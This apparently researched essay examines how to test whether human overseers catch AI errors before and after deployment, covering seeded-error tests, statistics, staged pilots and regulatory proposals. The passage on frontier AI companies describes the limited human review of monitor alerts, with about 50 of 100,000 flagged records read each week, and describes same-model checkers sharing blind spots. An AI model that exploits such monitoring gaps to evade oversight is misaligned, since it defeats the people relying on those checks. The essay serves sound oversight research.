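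*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly complete gate for AI agents that hand part of their work to people. The organisation sets a reliability target, uses half of its test cases to choose a rule for which work a person should review, and tests the rule unchanged on the other half. The rule qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on reliability reaches the target, so an average just above the target is not enough. In a trial with 750 clinical-audit cases, two agents had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to qualify at a target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

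The trial did not test the reviewers, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that they would resolve 90% of the cases they received. Suppose an agent handles 70% of cases alone and gets 95% of those right. Combined reliability is 93.5% if reviewers resolve 90% of the rest, but 84.5% if they resolve 60%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also calculate the lowest resolution rate at which a rule would still qualify. In this example, reviewers would have to resolve 85% of their cases to meet a target of 92%, ignoring statistical uncertainty. The organisation still has to find out whether its reviewers reach that rate.

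### Five candidate measures

| Measure | Link to harm | Data needed | Resistance to gaming | When to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Weak | A few minutes per operator | Very low | Before release and in use |
| Gap between estimated and actual reliability | Indirect | One answer per operator and an audited error rate | Low | After training, but more informative in use |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Direct | Very many audited cases if errors are rare | Fairly high | Stored cases before release, real errors only in use |
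| Detection of seeded errors after a long error-free run | Direct if seeded errors resemble real ones | Dozens of operators | Moderate | Months-long runs only in use |
| Delay before reliance adjusts | Direct for large changes | One or two changes per operator | Moderate | Mainly in simulation |

A questionnaire score can't serve as a gate, since it doesn't show whether trust is too high for the system. Raees and Papangelis also note that people can report high trust in a system that agrees with them without objective signs that they rely on it appropriately. And if operators know that a certain score would shut the system down, they can change their answers. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with an AI agent, separates how well people think they checked the work, what they did to check it, and whether they found and dealt with a seeded defect. Only the last can show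 that oversight worked.

The gap between estimated and actual reliability has a clear ideal value, zero. But an operator can memorize the audited figure and still approve every output without reading it. Before release, asking operators for an estimate mostly tests whether they remember their training. A small gap can also be a large misjudgment when errors are rare. An operator who expects one error in 10,000 from a system that makes one in 1,000 is off by only 0.09 percentage points, but expects only a tenth of the errors that will occur. A sensible use of the measure is to require a roughly correct estimate before operators start work with the system.

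How often operators accept wrong advice is the measure closest to harm, but it is hard to estimate for a very reliable system because the system makes few errors. An evaluator auditing random cases would need to check about 580 to find 29 errors if the system is wrong 5% of the time, but about 29,000 if it is wrong once in 1,000. Evaluators can avoid this problem by seeding errors, provided they resemble real ones.

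The delay before operators adjust their reliance matters when a system suddenly gets worse. Suppose the hospital's software starts to make one error in 100 cases, and operators catch 60% of errors until they notice the change and 90% afterwards. They then miss three extra errors for every 1,000 cases that pass before they notice. Lee suggests comparing people's reliance before and after a failure, to see whether a change in behaviour lasts beyond the case that prompted it. An evaluator can do this in a simulator by making the system worse at an unexpected moment, and later making it better to see whether reliance returns. But nobody should make live medical software worse on purpose, so in use the evaluator has to wait for accidental faults. Small changes are too hard to notice for a pass mark to be fair, so it is better for the organisation to detect them through audits and tell the operators.

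The hospital group should therefore base its gate on seeded errors and use real errors to check the result. The other measures are more useful for finding out why operators failed.

### How many seeded errors

Suppose operators catch exactly 90% of errors, and the results are independent. The chance that they catch *n* seeded errors in a row is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. If operators catch 29 out of 29, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90%. If the evaluator allows one miss, the test needs 46 errors.

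Such small tests rarely pass a bad team, but they also fail many good ones.

| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if operators catch 90% | If they catch 95% | If they catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |
| 200 | 12 | 3.2% | 80% | Almost 100% |

A team that catches 95% of errors meets the hospital's standard but would fail the 29-error test about three times in four. An organisation that expects its operators to be only slightly better than the threshold needs a much larger test. It also has to choose the size in advance, because adding 17 errors after seeing one miss in the first 29 would give it a second chance to pass.

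The calculation assumes that the results are independent, which is not true of several tests on the same operator. Someone who misses one seeded error is probably less careful than average and more likely to miss another. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of tests per operator and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between results from the same operator. With five tests each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so five tests on one person count for about 2.8 tests on different people (5 ÷ 1.8). To match 29 independent results, the evaluator needs about 53 tests, which takes 11 operators at five each. At this correlation, one operator's results never count for more than five independent results, however many tests that operator takes.

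The design effect is only a rule of thumb when operators miss almost nothing, but ignoring it is risky. Suppose six operators see five errors each. If all 30 results were independent, a team that catches 90% of errors would pass without a miss 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same operator, that rises to about 11% under a common statistical model of differences between people.

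The correlation can be much higher. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) used 0.75 when combining studies of clinicians working with AI. At that level, five tests on one person provide only as much information as 1.25 independent tests. An evaluator who has no estimate of the correlation yet should give each operator one test.

The hospital group also needs many different errors, drawn from the kinds that the software makes and that would do the most harm. If 29 operators all catch the same misplaced mark, the evaluator has learned only that operators catch that mark. Chatrath and colleagues likewise do not count repeated runs on one case as new cases.

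A team of 20 can't meet this standard with a test that gives each person one error. Even if they catch all 20, the result only shows that they catch at least 86% of errors. Small organisations that use the same system in similar ways could pool their results, but a hospital with an unusual workload couldn't assume that the pooled figure applies to it.

### A staged gate

The hospital group can't know before release how operators will behave after months of use, and it shouldn't release the software everywhere to find out. It can start with a limited release and add operators and patients as evidence accumulates. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) proposes a similar sequence for governments, in which researchers test how people use an algorithm, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and the agency keeps monitoring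 its use after adoption.

**Simulation.** Forty randomly chosen operators work through realistic cases under their usual time pressure and interruptions. Each encounters ten seeded errors over several sessions. If results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 results carry about as much information as 143 independent ones, and operators have to catch about 94% of the errors to show that they catch at least 90% in general. The evaluator also checks that they reject no more than 2% of correct results. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a framework for military AI, also makes the readiness of the people involved an explicit checkpoint, with a minimum before first deployment and further improvement during early use. It adds that people often need the actual system or a high-fidelity simulator to become fully ready.

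A simulation probably overstates how many errors operators will catch at work, so the group has good reason to stop if operators fail in one. If they pass, the group has reason to try a pilot but not a full release.

**Limited pilot.** According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled oversight studies mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures, and researchers have only begun to explore how people oversee AI in real settings. The pilot therefore tests oversight during real work. At a few hospitals, 61 operators use the software for 12 weeks, while a second person checks every scan to protect patients. Each operator sees one seeded error at a random moment in the last four weeks, after handling 2,000 to 3,000 scans and meeting only two or three real errors. The operators pass if at most two of the 61 miss their seeded error. They may be less careful because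 they know about the second check, which would make the test stricter.

The evaluator should not choose operators for the test on the basis of a month without reported errors. Some of these operators will have encountered no errors, but others will have missed the errors they encountered, so the test would include too many careless operators.

After release, 50 of the 200 operators are tested each quarter with one seeded error each, so each operator sees about one a year. Reusing the pilot's strict rule every quarter would repeatedly suspend a good system by chance, so the group sets separate rules for continued use.

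| Seeded errors missed, out of 50 | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Continues |
| 6 to 9 | Adds a second check and runs a larger test within a month |
| 10 or more | Suspends the software and investigates |

A team that catches 95% of errors would trigger extra checks in about 4% of quarters. If the catch rate fell to 80%, the rules would lead to extra checks or a suspension 95% of the time. If it fell to 70%, the group would suspend the software 96% of the time.

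The group also needs rules for events between tests. If an operator accepts an error that seriously harms a patient, the group stops using the software for that kind of scan while it investigates. If audits show that the software is wrong more than once in 1,000 cases, the group recalculates the required catch rate and adds checks until operators meet the new rate. If a hospital skips a quarterly test, the group counts that test as failed, since otherwise the busiest hospitals could avoid testing altogether.

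These rules will work only if the hospitals can manage without the software. If they have dismissed the people who used to read scans, or if those people have lost the skill, nobody will dare to suspend the software. The group has to pay for a working alternative for as long as it relies on the gate.

**Retesting after updates.** According to Chatrath and colleagues, an organisation can recalculate from existing results if it changes only its target or its estimate of costs, but it has to run the tests again if it changes the agent, its tools or the kinds of case it handles. In the hospital, each software update restarts the audit of the error rate. The group also repeats the simulation with errors that the new version makes, because operators may have learned to spot only the old ones. Operators' habits carry over between versions, so the group needs another 12-week pilot only if the update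 changes what the software does or how it presents its results. Monthly updates would make even the simulations expensive, which is a good reason to update a high-stakes system less often.

### Proposals to put these measures into regulation

A checklist is one way to check compliance with existing legal duties. For recruitment software, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) derives questions from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, such as whether overseers have adequate training to recognise risks. Answering yes doesn't show whether recruiters catch any errors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes oversight as "fictional" when reviewers lack the practical capacity to judge independently, and recommends explicit tests of their power to review.

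Langer and colleagues compare checklists with empirical tests, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and an evaluator records whether they detect and override its errors. They expect practice to fall between the two, and suggest using a test when the checklist result is unclear. That would save money, but an organisation can get a clear checklist result and still have operators who miss most errors. For high-stakes systems, it would be safer to require the test regardless of the checklist result.

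Cabitza and colleagues propose a reliance score as a criterion for approving and certifying medical AI that gives a second opinion. They define *appropriate reliance* as the share of cases in which the clinician rightly follows or rightly rejects the AI's advice. They call a score below 0.2 "insufficient" and one of 0.6 or more "excellent". In simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, the combined score was 0.28, which they class as "poor". Clinicians failed to use correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice, so a gate based only on the second error would have missed the more common one.

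The cut-offs are not yet suitable for a gate, because Cabitza and colleagues do not derive them from harm. The score also depends heavily on how often the clinician and the AI disagree. When both are right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician becomes more confident. In the running example, the person and the system disagree in 260 of 2,000 cases. If nobody's confidence changed, operators who handled every disagreement perfectly would score 0.13, or "insufficient". The example's actual operators would score 0.08 in month 1 and 0.10 in month 6, so the score would improve even though they accepted twice as many errors. Cabitza and colleagues want to validate the measure in live clinical work before regulators use it.

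Another proposal concerns AI companies that let AI agents do much of the companies' research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that these companies report to the US government how many deliberately seeded flaws, such as a hidden weakness in a piece of code, get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They would also report how often staff override seeded bad proposals for major decisions, and how long people take to review an alert and fix the problem. Besides airport screening, the paper cites clinical laboratories in the United States, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions.

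Testing the whole chain, from monitors to reviewers, is sensible because even good reviewers can't catch flaws they are never shown. Suppose monitors flag 80% of seeded flaws, and people review half of those flags and recognise 90% of the flaws they review. The company then catches only 36% of the seeded flaws. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them after automated filtering. The share of flaws caught therefore depends mostly on how well the filter chooses those 50.

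Pistillo and colleagues have found no published test of the people who review these monitors' alerts. They also accept that seeded tests plausibly overstate real detection. They propose a reporting requirement without a pass mark, so a company could report that 64% of seeded flaws got through and continue as before. The reports would still give a regulator the data for setting a threshold later. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists possible consequences familiar from other kinds of regulation, namely mandatory retraining, renewed certification, and restricting or withdrawing approval.

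Cost is a serious objection to all such tests. Langer and colleagues point out that they require experts in studying people, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. In the hospital example, the quarterly test takes only 50 decisions, but somebody has to prepare convincing errors, audit the software and make sure the results are reported honestly. A group with 200 operators can afford this for a tool that affects 200,000 scans a month. A small business probably can't, so regulators could let its supplier organise pooled tests, provided the business still checks some of its own cases.

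### Training for the test

Once test results have consequences, operators will prepare for the tests. This is fine if they get better at finding real errors. But if they learn to recognize seeded errors, or warn one another when a test begins, their scores will rise without patients being any safer.

The evaluator can make this harder by using each error only a few times and spreading the tests over the whole quarter. A comparison with real errors shows whether these precautions have worked. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, offers a suitable measure for software security:

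ratio = share of the system's own errors missed ÷ share of independently seeded errors missed

If operators miss 10% of seeded errors but 30% of the software's real errors, the ratio of real to seeded miss rates is 3, and the hospital group shouldn't count the test as a pass. The ratio is very uncertain when there are few real errors, so the group would have to pool data over several quarters to estimate it.

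Managers have more opportunities to game the test than operators do. They can choose the best operators, leave out difficult errors or repeat a failed test until the team passes. A team that catches only 90% of errors has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-error test once, but almost 18% of passing at least once in four attempts. The group can prevent this by having someone outside the project choose the operators at random, hold the seeded errors and publish every attempt. Chatrath and colleagues' rule also helps, because it requires the organisation to change something after a failure and then test it on new cases.

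### When a pass excuses a poor system

Green's main objection is that human oversight makes people comfortable with algorithms they should not use at all. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose a system to operators who have little control over it. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

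A gate that tests only the operators could make this worse. Suppose Detroit's officers had passed a test showing that they caught 90% of false matches. Out of 100 matches, they would still have accepted about ten false ones and at most four correct ones. The department could have cited the test as proof of careful oversight even though most of the matches its officers accepted were wrong.

The gate should also set a minimum accuracy for the system itself, however well operators catch its errors. A hospital group, for example, could refuse any software that is wrong more than once in 500 cases. The group should also name the executive who accepts the remaining risk, so that a missed error doesn't automatically become the fault of whoever clicked "confirm".

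That reply answers only part of Green's objection. Some critics oppose police use of facial recognition, even when it is accurate, because of what it does to people's rights, and better oversight would only make it easier to defend. A gate can test whether operators catch errors, but an organisation must first decide separately whether it should use the system for the intended purpose.

### When operators fail

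If operators fail, adding more human review helps when they were too busy or had too little training, but not when the task is beyond what people can do. Green argues that checking an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own, and that training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Ghanem adds that an operator who lacks the time, information or skill to check an action "is not oversight and should not be counted as such".

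Redesign is often the next step, but the new design needs the same test as the original. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that showed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An organisation that judged the new display by speed or confidence would have approved it.

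Automated checks can do better than people at some tasks. Anthropic changed its coding agent's default partly because an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its August 2026 test, far more than people did. The company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Ghanem would let software act alone when someone can quickly undo its actions, within limits that an accountable person sets, and have people audit a sample afterwards. He argues that this catches more errors than asking people to approve every action, because people become complacent when they have to approve so many. He bases this on research into complacency and hasn't compared the two arrangements directly, so an organisation should test both before choosing.

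An automated check must also pass a gate, including the limit on false alarms. If it comes from the same model as the system it checks, it may miss the same errors. Ghanem's ratio can reveal this. A checker that misses 5% of independently seeded errors but 20% of the system's own has a ratio of 4, so its score on seeded errors greatly overstates the protection it gives. He recommends measuring the ratio again whenever either model changes.

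The hospital group could also keep the software only for the kinds of scan where its errors are rare or easy to spot. If neither people nor automated checks can bring the remaining errors below the limit, Green's remedy is to improve the system and, if that fails, to stop using it.
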